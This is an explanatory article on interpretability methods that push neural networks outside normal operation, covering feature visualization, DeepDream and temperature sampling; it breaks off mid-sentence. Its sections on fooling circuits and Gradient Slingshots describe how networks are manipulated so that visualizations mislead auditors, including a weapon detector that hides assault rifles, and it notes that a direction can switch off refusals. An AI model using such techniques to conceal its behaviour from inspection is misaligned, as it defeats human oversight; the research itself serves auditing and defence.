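# What pushing neural networks out of normal operating regimes reveals about their internals

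## Normal operation and the ways of leaving it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The resulting program works, but nobody knows quite how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the computations inside the network as well as its outputs. Researchers often push a network into a state that ordinary use never produces and record what happens. They amplify whatever one part of it responds to, sample its text at extreme settings, add noise, delete components, or add something to its internal numbers. It is harder to tell whether the results describe the network as it ordinarily runs,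 and the answer depends first on what "ordinarily" means.

### From input to output

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers, processes it through layers of units, and returns a label such as "elephant". Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which are learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that photograph. A layer's activations, written as a list, are a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that early work on the classifier AlexNet found edge detectors in the first layers and responses to increasingly complex patterns in later layers.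 The last layer produces one score, or logit, per label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials, so a label whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability.

A transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handles text. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Each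 layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, so that whatever the model has computed at "France" can reach "is". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of ordinary units, then works on each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream at any point is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + …

where h₀ is the starting vector and a and m are the attention and MLP outputs of each layer so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can drop one term or add a new one and let the rest of the computation carry on.

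After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns these logits into the next-token distribution, which for this prompt should put most of its weight on "Paris". The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Features, directions and superposition

Some units in a neural network respond to nearly one thing, such as the units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many others respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation that much later work takes as its starting point. They describe a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, as a direction in activation space, a fixed vector that need not line up with any single unit. On their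 account, the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that curve or need several dimensions.

If directions need not be at right angles, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In the smallest example, Elhage and colleagues compress five features into two numbers, h = Wx, where x lists the features and the columns of W are their directions. They then try to recover the features as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b contains a constant for each feature. When all five features are usually present, training keeps the two most important, at right angles, and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite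 directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement can give the wrong output when two features are present together. Suppose each direction has length 1 and the directions are numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the other two. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so the output contains only feature 1, somewhat weakened. When features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, they partly cancel, and their own readings fall to 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. After the constant and the ReLU are applied, the output wrongly contains only feature 2. But if features are independent and each is absent 90% of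 the time, any given pair occurs together in only one input in a hundred, which is rare enough that training still produces this arrangement.

Large models have room for far more features. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store and read out exponentially many features if few are active at once. It is less settled whether real models do this. In 2024 researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the result as direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large language models, partly because the extraction method can return interpretable features even without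 superposition. Their caution seems right, because a method built to find many directions will find many.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. It converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by that list. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total size of the numbers in the list. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when a team ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million directions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

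### What counts as normal

To define a normal regime, a researcher has to choose a distribution of inputs, run the network on inputs drawn from it without interfering, and record the activations at a chosen point. These are the natural activations. An activation is off-distribution if its values fall outside the range of the natural activations or occur in combinations not found among them.

Normal operation for a chatbot differs between holding a conversation and processing web pages, so the choice of inputs matters. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on general text usually lack good directions for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have them.

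The activations a network produces in normal operation occupy a small part of its activation space. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie on a ring, in calendar order. When the team moved the activation around the ring from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days between. When they moved it in a straight line between the same two points, it crossed the middle of the ring, where none of the questions had produced activations, and the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

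Natural activations concentrate in a region called the activation manifold, whose dimension has proved difficult to estimate. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates that the manifold uses 1 to 3% of the available dimensions in six small language models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives good reason to distrust such percentages. It proves that in almost all standard networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the usual estimators regularly show it rising. Their estimates are also far too low in high dimensions.

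An activation can leave the manifold even when each of its coordinates is within its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a disc of radius r as their example. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

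Checks of an activation's overall size and angle can therefore miss odd combinations within it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports one such check. The altered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, against a natural spread of 0.90 to 1.11, and their cosine similarity to the originals (1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.99. These results suggest that the alterations caused no gross disruption, but they are weaker evidence against odd combinations, because natural activations at those positions already had similarities of 0.997 or more with one another, so the measure can barely distinguish them.

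### Where each intervention acts

In amplification, the researcher leaves the network unchanged and alters an image step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit. Temperature changes how the output is sampled. The sampling program divides every logit by a number T before the softmax, and a T above 1 flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. The activations that produce the first unlikely token are still natural, and the model has unusual input to process only after that token is added to the text.

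The other three interventions change the network's internals directly. Noise adds random numbers to the weights or activations. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or some other value meant to remove its information. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the stream, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Activation patching is a related method that takes its replacement values from a real run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The researcher records an activation from the first run and uses it to replace the matching activation in the second. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about the country. It may not carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Although the patched value comes from a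 real run, it may not normally occur alongside the other activations in the second run.

### What a network can do and what it does

Experiments like these support two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. One is that an intervention can make the network behave in a certain way. The other is that the network uses the same mechanism on ordinary inputs.

In the pentagon example, if features 1 and 3 never occur together in the data, a researcher who adds direction 1 while feature 3 is present at full strength will see output 2 come on every time. Anyone could replicate this finding, but it would be a mistake to conclude that direction 1 is part of how the network detects feature 2, because that combination never arises on ordinary inputs.

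The same gap exists in any network. The layers after the point of intervention compute an output for any activation, including those that no input produces, but training shaped their outputs only on the activations that the training inputs produced. Their outputs for other activations are a by-product of that training. A gap can remain even when the altered state is realistic. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of it.

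Some questions need only the first kind of claim. For example, if a developer wants to know whether someone with access to a model's internals could switch off its refusals, one successful intervention is enough to show that they could. Grant and colleagues argue more generally that the harm in an unnatural activation depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

### The case for extreme conditions, and against

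Ordinary inputs often can't show what causes a network's behaviour, because the possible causes tend to occur together. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, and others that recognise elephants by their hide more than their shape. If every fish in a collection is pictured with fingers, watching the classifier on that collection won't reveal which of the two it relies on, so someone has to separate them. Neurologists have long used injuries to separate abilities that normally occur together. A patient who loses fluent speech but still understands speech is evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different tissue. Similarly, engineers load a test beam until it breaks because everyday traffic does not reveal which joint will fail first. Deployed models also receive inputs that nobody planned for, some from people trying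 to break them, so a weakness that appears only under abnormal conditions may matter later.

However, the state under study may never occur outside the experiment. Grant and colleagues observe that researchers who use causal interventions assume the resulting internal states are realistic, often without testing this, even when they multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues tested three popular methods, including SAE reconstruction, and each moved activations further from the natural ones than natural variation would explain. This does not invalidate the methods, and small departures may be harmless on an activation plateau, a region where the output barely changes. But a large departure can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

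In both cases, the experiment goes outside the data. Separating fish from fingers requires a combination that the data lack, so a rule that every intervention must stay within the data would lose the benefit along with the risk. It is more useful to distinguish states that are rare from states that no input can produce. A photograph of fingers without a fish may be missing from the collection, but anyone could take one, and the classifier's response to it shows how it handles photographs. An activation at 15 times its natural size may not correspond to any photograph or sentence.

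## Amplifying what a unit responds to with DeepDream and feature visualization

Amplification changes only the image a network receives, so every activation it produces is one that some image can cause, though perhaps not an image a camera would record. Researchers use the method to make pictures of what a unit responds to, but the unit may not respond to the same thing in photographs.

### Gradient ascent on an image

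During training, the images stay fixed and a program adjusts the weights. Amplification does the reverse. A researcher picks a unit in a trained network, starts from an image of random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation, a list with one entry for each number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number increased slightly, so adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the activation. The researcher repeats this hundreds or thousands of times:

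xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ε ∇f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, f(xᵢ) is the activation, ∇f is its gradient and ε is a small step size. This procedure is gradient ascent, and the final image is a feature visualization.

If a unit computes only a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, the gradient is w at every step, so gradient ascent gradually turns the image into a picture of the unit's weights. For a unit deeper in the network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so different starting images can lead to different pictures.

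In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compare several choices of f, the quantity to maximize. They made most of their pictures by maximizing a whole channel, which is the grid of activations a convolutional network produces when it applies one set of weights at every position in the image. To picture a class such as "banana", they maximized its logit, the score the network computes before converting scores to probabilities. Maximizing the probability instead gave worse images, perhaps because lowering the other classes' logits also raises the probability, even if the image looks no more like a banana.

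DeepDream, introduced in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), uses the same procedure to amplify a whole layer instead of a chosen unit. It usually starts from a photograph and raises the sum of the layer's squared activations, a₁² + a₂² + …. The gradient of this sum is 2a₁∇a₁ + 2a₂∇a₂ + …, so each unit's gradient is weighted by its current activation. A unit at 3 gets three times the weight of a unit at 1, and the gap between them tends to grow. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka summarised the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one, until a detailed bird appears.

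The results depend on the layer, the photograph and the training data. Amplifying lower layers adds strokes and simple ornament, while amplifying higher layers adds whole objects. Horizons fill with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appear among leaves. Clouds tended to turn into animals because the network behind many of the pictures was trained mostly on images of animals. These pictures are good evidence that the network contains units for birds and dogs, but poor evidence about how it handles the original photograph. A bird unit needs only a slight activation to start the loop, and in an ordinary run that activation might not have affected the label at all.

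### Noise and the ways of suppressing it

Plain gradient ascent usually produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the network, rather than a recognisable object. Olah and colleagues relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use activation maximization both to visualize units and to generate adversarial examples.

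The noise arises partly because ascent can change so many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If ascent moves each of them a little in the direction that helps, the small effects add up to a large activation, and nothing in the formula requires the changes to form a shape. The network's design also adds a checkerboard pattern. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice, so the gradient tends to be larger at those pixels. Olah and colleagues think this effect matters but say they do not fully understand where the noise comes from.

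To get a readable picture, researchers add a regularizer, a constraint that favours some images over others. Blurring the image slightly at each step, or penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, suppresses noise but also weakens genuine edges. Another method, jitter, randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. A noise pattern usually depends on exact alignment with the filters, so its effect fades when the image moves, but a unit that responds to eyes still responds when the eye moves four pixels. Over many steps, ascent therefore reinforces the eye and not the noise. The 2017 recipe ran for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also represented the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that fine patterns developed more slowly than they otherwise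 would.

A stronger option is to search only among the outputs of a second network that generates realistic images. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues place all these choices on a spectrum from unconstrained ascent, which can find patterns that have no connection with real use, to picking real photographs from the dataset, which brings back every misleading correlation in it.

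Part of any finished picture therefore comes from the regularizer. When Olah and colleagues kept the same target and changed only the scaling of the waves and colours, the pictures came out quite different. A detail that persists under several regularizers is more likely to reflect what the unit responds to.

### Pictures that agreed with other evidence

Unlike a search through photographs, synthesis can separate features that always occur together in the data, but a single synthesized picture can mislead. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed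 a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, which a single picture could have hidden.

In the best-known finding of this kind, Mordvintsev and colleagues amplified the label "dumbbell" and got images of dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the classifier also uses the arm when it labels ordinary photographs, and a dumbbell lying alone on the floor should get a lower score than one held by an arm. They did not report testing this, though it would be easy to do, and the generated images don't show how much an arm adds to the score of a real photograph.

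Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied curve detectors far more closely in *Curve Detectors* (2020), spending months on a family of ten units in one layer of InceptionV1. Each unit seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. Visualization always produced curves, even when the optimization rewarded variety. They then used photographs to test one unit, which was active in 11% of cases. The crops that activated it most contained curves at its preferred orientation. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and the most negative sums before the ReLU came from curves facing another way.

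Many of the strongest examples were clocks, so someone looking only at photographs might have taken the unit for a clock detector. To rule this out, the team calculated which units in the previous layer had contributed to each activation, and found that the contributions came from curves. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 crops by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels separated cleanly by activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average activation. The team attributes part of the large remainder to labelling errors, because the calculation also revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

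They then rotated images and found that as one unit's response fell, the response of the next unit in the family rose. Simple drawings of curves drove units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), worked out the units' algorithm from their weights and used it to build artificial curve units by hand, which responded approximately as the originals did.

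This is about as strong as the evidence for any single feature gets, but most of the evidence for how the units behave on ordinary inputs comes from the photographs and the rotation experiments. Cammarata and colleagues warn that a unit could behave quite differently at moderate activations than at its extreme. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could alter the activation by several standard deviations, so even a well-understood unit does not detect curves reliably under every condition.

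Neuroscientists have tested synthesized images on living brains. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT matched neurons in V4, a middle stage of the animal visual system, to units in a network by comparing their responses to the same images. They then used the network to design images meant to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and showed these to the animals. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the neurons were on average about 40% more active than for natural images like those in the network's training data. For most of the neurons tested, the team could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbours' activity.

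This result is stronger evidence than a striking picture because the team made the images with a network and tested them on monkeys' neurons. Images that only exploited quirks of the network would be unlikely to drive those neurons. But the network predicted responses to natural images with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 54% for the synthetic ones. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, found a similar gap in V4 recordings from three macaques. A standard network's predictions had a correlation above 0.6 for 85% of the neurons on natural images, but for only 38% on synthetic ones. When they fitted the link between network and brain to synthetic images instead, predictions for those images improved, but almost none of the improvement carried over to natural ones. The network can therefore find images that drive a neuron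 beyond its usual range without reliably predicting how the neuron responds there in general.

A strongly activating image also incompletely describes a biological neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that a single visual neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Suppression can be just as specific as activation. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a coherent set of images consistently reduces the activity of some macaque V4 neurons, such as images with a different arrangement of contours or colours.

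### How a picture can mislead

In the best of these cases, researchers compared the picture with something else. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what a picture can establish on its own. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on the relevant test data, and they found two ways to do this.

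The first, a fooling circuit, uses six units. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The team trains a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that gradient ascent is working on. This is an easy task, since ascent starts from noise and its images remain distinguishable from photographs at every step. Two intermediate units, B and C, then act as gates, and A is the unit that an investigator would visualize. With k as a very large constant, the circuit amounts to

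B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, the classifier's output E is 1, which pushes B far below zero. The ReLU then sets B to zero, so A equals the feather activation F. For example, a photograph with a feather activation of 5 and a doughnut activation of 2 gives A = 5. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals the doughnut activation D. The gradient then flows only through the doughnut unit, so gradient ascent produces an image of a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as a photograph.

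Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, which let them shuffle the units' pictures across the whole layer. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a hand-made filter. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from the classifier, which was right 99.49% of the time.

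Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on visualizations usually producing much larger activations than photographs do. The team added silent units to a layer of another network, ResNet-50, each with a negative constant large enough to keep it at zero for natural images. A silent unit switched on only when ascent pushed the activation beyond its natural range, and it then determined the picture. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change. A silent unit is a hidden pathway built on purpose, and a later question for language models is whether such pathways also arise without anyone building them.

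Few networks contain sabotage of this kind, so the more important experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualization of the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity in each layer with a rank correlation, which they rescaled so that 1 meant the visualization was as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs were to one another, and 0 meant it was only as similar as photographs of different classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

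Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have odd colours and still show a cat. But the similarity scores stayed low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a useful picture of a cat ought to match photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is a little stronger than the measurement supports. Even photographs of different things share features, such as realistic lighting and backgrounds, that a synthesized picture lacks. A score of 0 could therefore hide some real resemblance to cats. One could test this by checking whether the synthesized cat picture is closer to photographs of cats than to photographs of aeroplanes. The existing test does show that the picture strongly activates the unit by a very different route through the network from the one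 a photograph takes.

### Why the maximum leaves so much open

Even with a better regularizer, visualization can at best find the images that activate a unit most and least, along with those two activations. Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what someone can infer from these about the unit's response to all other images.

Suppose an "image" has a single pixel x, between 0 and 1, and two units respond to it. Unit f rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1. Unit g climbs steeply from 0 to 0.9 as x goes from 0 to 0.1, then rises slowly to 1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so perfect visualization gives identical results for the two. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.06 and g is about 0.94. If x measured how much of a dog is visible, f would be nearly inactive until almost the whole dog was in view, while g would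 respond strongly to the tip of a tail.

Someone who knew only the two extremes could do no better at x = 0.5 than guess the midpoint, and would be off by 0.44 either way. Sharper corners bring the error arbitrarily close to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for any method of predicting activations from the extremes and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the method is off by at least half the range on some input. They also prove that no method can reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold for neural networks, including trained ones, and for functions that only increase.

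The images that minimize and maximize a unit's activation don't determine its response to other images, even if the unit only computes a weighted sum of two pixels. The sums 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both smallest when the pixels are 0 and largest when they are 1, but for an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The extremes determine the rest only for functions such as a constant or a straight line in one variable. If an investigator already knows that a unit's activation changes very slowly from image to image, they can tell whether its response to another image is nearer the maximum or the minimum, but real units are often sensitive to small changes.

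The theorem rules out a guarantee that pictures won't mislead, but it doesn't show that they usually do, because the second unit in the proof may be one that training would rarely produce. The same reasoning applies to photographs if a researcher looks only at the few that activate a unit most. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling photographs across the whole range of activations, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves.

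### Gradient Slingshots

A fooling circuit adds units, so an inspector could find it by examining the network's architecture. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieve a similar deception by retraining the existing weights. Gradient ascent starts from a known kind of noise and moves through images that look nothing like photographs, so an attacker can change the unit's response along that path while leaving its response to photographs almost unchanged.

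Suppose that the attacker wants the picture to show a target image t. Along a tunnel of images from the starting noise to t, retraining gives the unit the response

f(x) = C − (γ/2)‖t − x‖²

where C and γ are constants and ‖t − x‖ is the distance to the target. The gradient is γ(t − x), which points straight at t, so every step of ascent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, fifty steps leave about half a percent of the original distance. A further term in the training penalises any change in the activations that photographs produce. The proof covers only plain ascent, but the attack also worked in experiments with jitter and other regularizers.

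Bareeva and colleagues altered ResNet-50 so that the picture produced for its "wolf spider" unit resembled a target photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The picture took on the dog's eyes and coat and the ball's green, but not the photograph's composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still picked out wolf spiders as well as before. They also built a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and deliberately mislabelled assault rifles as harmless. A picture of the internal feature for rifles would have helped an auditor discover the fault, but after the attack it resembled a penguin. The detector still classed every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.30% to 98.04%.

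Their remedy is for an auditor to look at the photographs that activate the unit most, because the attack has to preserve the unit's behaviour on photographs. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the attack, and none of the 100 showed a penguin. For the wolf spider unit, about 72 were the same, although the top photograph after the attack showed a Dalmatian. An auditor who found a penguin in the visualization and rifles in the photographs would know that something was wrong. This check requires suitable photographs, and an attacker who anticipates it may be able to defeat it, since other researchers have shown that retraining can also change which photographs activate a unit most.

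### What people learn from the pictures

If visualizations explain a unit, they should help people predict what it does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 most and least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized images, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs also helped more than synthesized images for channels that looked especially easy to interpret.

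Supporters of visualization could answer that this test doesn't measure its main advantage, which is to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different part hidden by a square in the average colour of the pixels it covered. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If people could tell from a visualization that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to its face, they should be able to predict which square would reduce the activation more.

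Participants who saw synthesized images were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no examples, so the images helped. But participants who saw real photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of real and synthesized images were also right 66% to 67% of the time. The study detected no advantage for synthesized images over these alternatives, even on a task that should have favored them.

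A later experiment casts doubt on the absolute scores in tests like the one from 2020. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated such a test but replaced the most activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The examples that activated the unit least were still shown, so people could work out the answer by elimination. Earlier work had ranked ResNet-50 as easier to interpret, at 83% against 80%, but the transformer came out ahead when scores were measured from these new baselines.

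Elimination probably does not explain why photographs did better than synthesized images, though. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones, which rules out elimination, and photographs still did better, by 73% to 65%.

Defenders of feature visualization usually accept most of this, and treat the images as a source of hypotheses to be tested with other evidence. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualization would never be fully satisfactory by itself, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about one. Both groups advise using it together with examples from the dataset. Dataset photographs are natural inputs, but a curve detector can look like a clock detector if many of the photographs that activate it contain clocks. Synthesized images avoid that correlation,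 but may depend on a response that no photograph ever evokes. When the two disagree, the photographs are the better guide to ordinary behaviour, provided that they include ones that activate the unit moderately and weakly as well as those that activate it most strongly.

### Newer vision models

Most of these results come from InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The older visualization methods work poorly on them. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that both the 2017 method and a more recent one, MACO, filled the image with repetitive patterns hard to interpret. MACO fixes the strength of each wave in the image at the level of a typical photograph, and gradient ascent changes only the waves' positions.

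VITAL adjusts an image to match the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing a unit's activation. It records the activations that a set of photographs produces in several layers, then changes the image until its own activations have a similar distribution. It sorts both lists of activations from smallest to largest and penalizes differences between values at the same rank. A picture with a hundred copies of a dog's eye would score badly, because photographs of dogs do not produce so many high activations at once. For units inside the network, VITAL uses the photographs that activate the unit most, so the image may include grass from those photographs as well as a bird's beak. VITAL therefore gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

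Görgün and colleagues report that the resulting pictures are easier to understand on both old and new architectures, including in a study with human participants. The approach addresses the complaint by Geirhos and colleagues by making the pictures produce activations like those of photographs in the layers where older pictures did not. But it moves the method towards the dataset end of the spectrum. A picture that has to match the activations of chosen photographs is less likely to exploit an unnatural response, but also less likely to reveal anything those photographs lack.

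It is less clear whether newer methods help people predict a unit's behaviour. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 174 participants that used the covered-square task to compare MACO with older methods and with no visualization. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer. The units came from the output layer, where each has a known label, so the result is weak evidence about the harder case of units inside the network.

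Colin and colleagues then tested six vision transformers with a task that participants could not solve by elimination. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features and gave participants three aids for each: a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs, and maps of where the feature was active in each photograph. Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer trained in the ordinary way to label images had the highest median score, 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored lower, from 79.7 for CLIP down to 71 for Meta's DINOv2, and models that performed better on other visual tasks did not tend to score higher. Features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image tended to be easier to locate.

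Because participants saw all three aids together, the experiment cannot show how much the synthesized pictures contributed. It does show that people given such material can perform above chance on current models. In a companion task, participants described features in their own words and rated their confidence out of 5. Of the six models, they were most confident about DINOv2, at 3.68 on average, although its features were the hardest to locate and participants agreed least about what they represented.

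## Sampling text at high temperature

Amplification changes a network's input directly. Temperature changes it only indirectly, through the tokens that the sampling program draws.

### The draw and the feedback

For each possible next token i, the network computes a logit zᵢ. The sampling program then draws token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1, the token probabilities are those that training fitted to the data. At T = 0, the program takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If one logit is d higher than another, its token is exp(d/T) times as likely, so a gap of 2 gives a ratio of 7.4 at T = 1 and 2.7 at T = 2. As T grows without limit, this ratio approaches 1 and all tokens become almost equally likely, but their order of probability never changes.

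The division by T happens after the network has finished computing, so temperature, unlike noise added inside the network, affects only which token is drawn, not the activations at the current step.

The drawn token then becomes part of the input, so temperature changes both the current choice and the inputs that follow, as Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) point out in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the program draws "turnip". At the next step the network processes "The capital of France is turnip". Its activations are its normal response to an odd sentence, the same as if someone had typed it. After fifty such draws, though, the text may resemble nothing in the training data. This feedback is the only way that temperature can push the network out of its normal regime.

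A researcher can study the draw alone by computing the high-temperature probabilities at each position in ordinary text, without adding any drawn tokens. To study feedback alone, the researcher can generate odd text first, then either record the network's activations on it or switch back to T = 1 and let the model continue. Most of the experiments below combine the draw and the feedback, so working out which one produced a result takes some care.

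### How a large vocabulary takes over

Suppose one token is likely and there are 50,000 others, each with a logit 15 lower. Each of the others has exp(−15/T) times the probability of the likely token, so their combined share is

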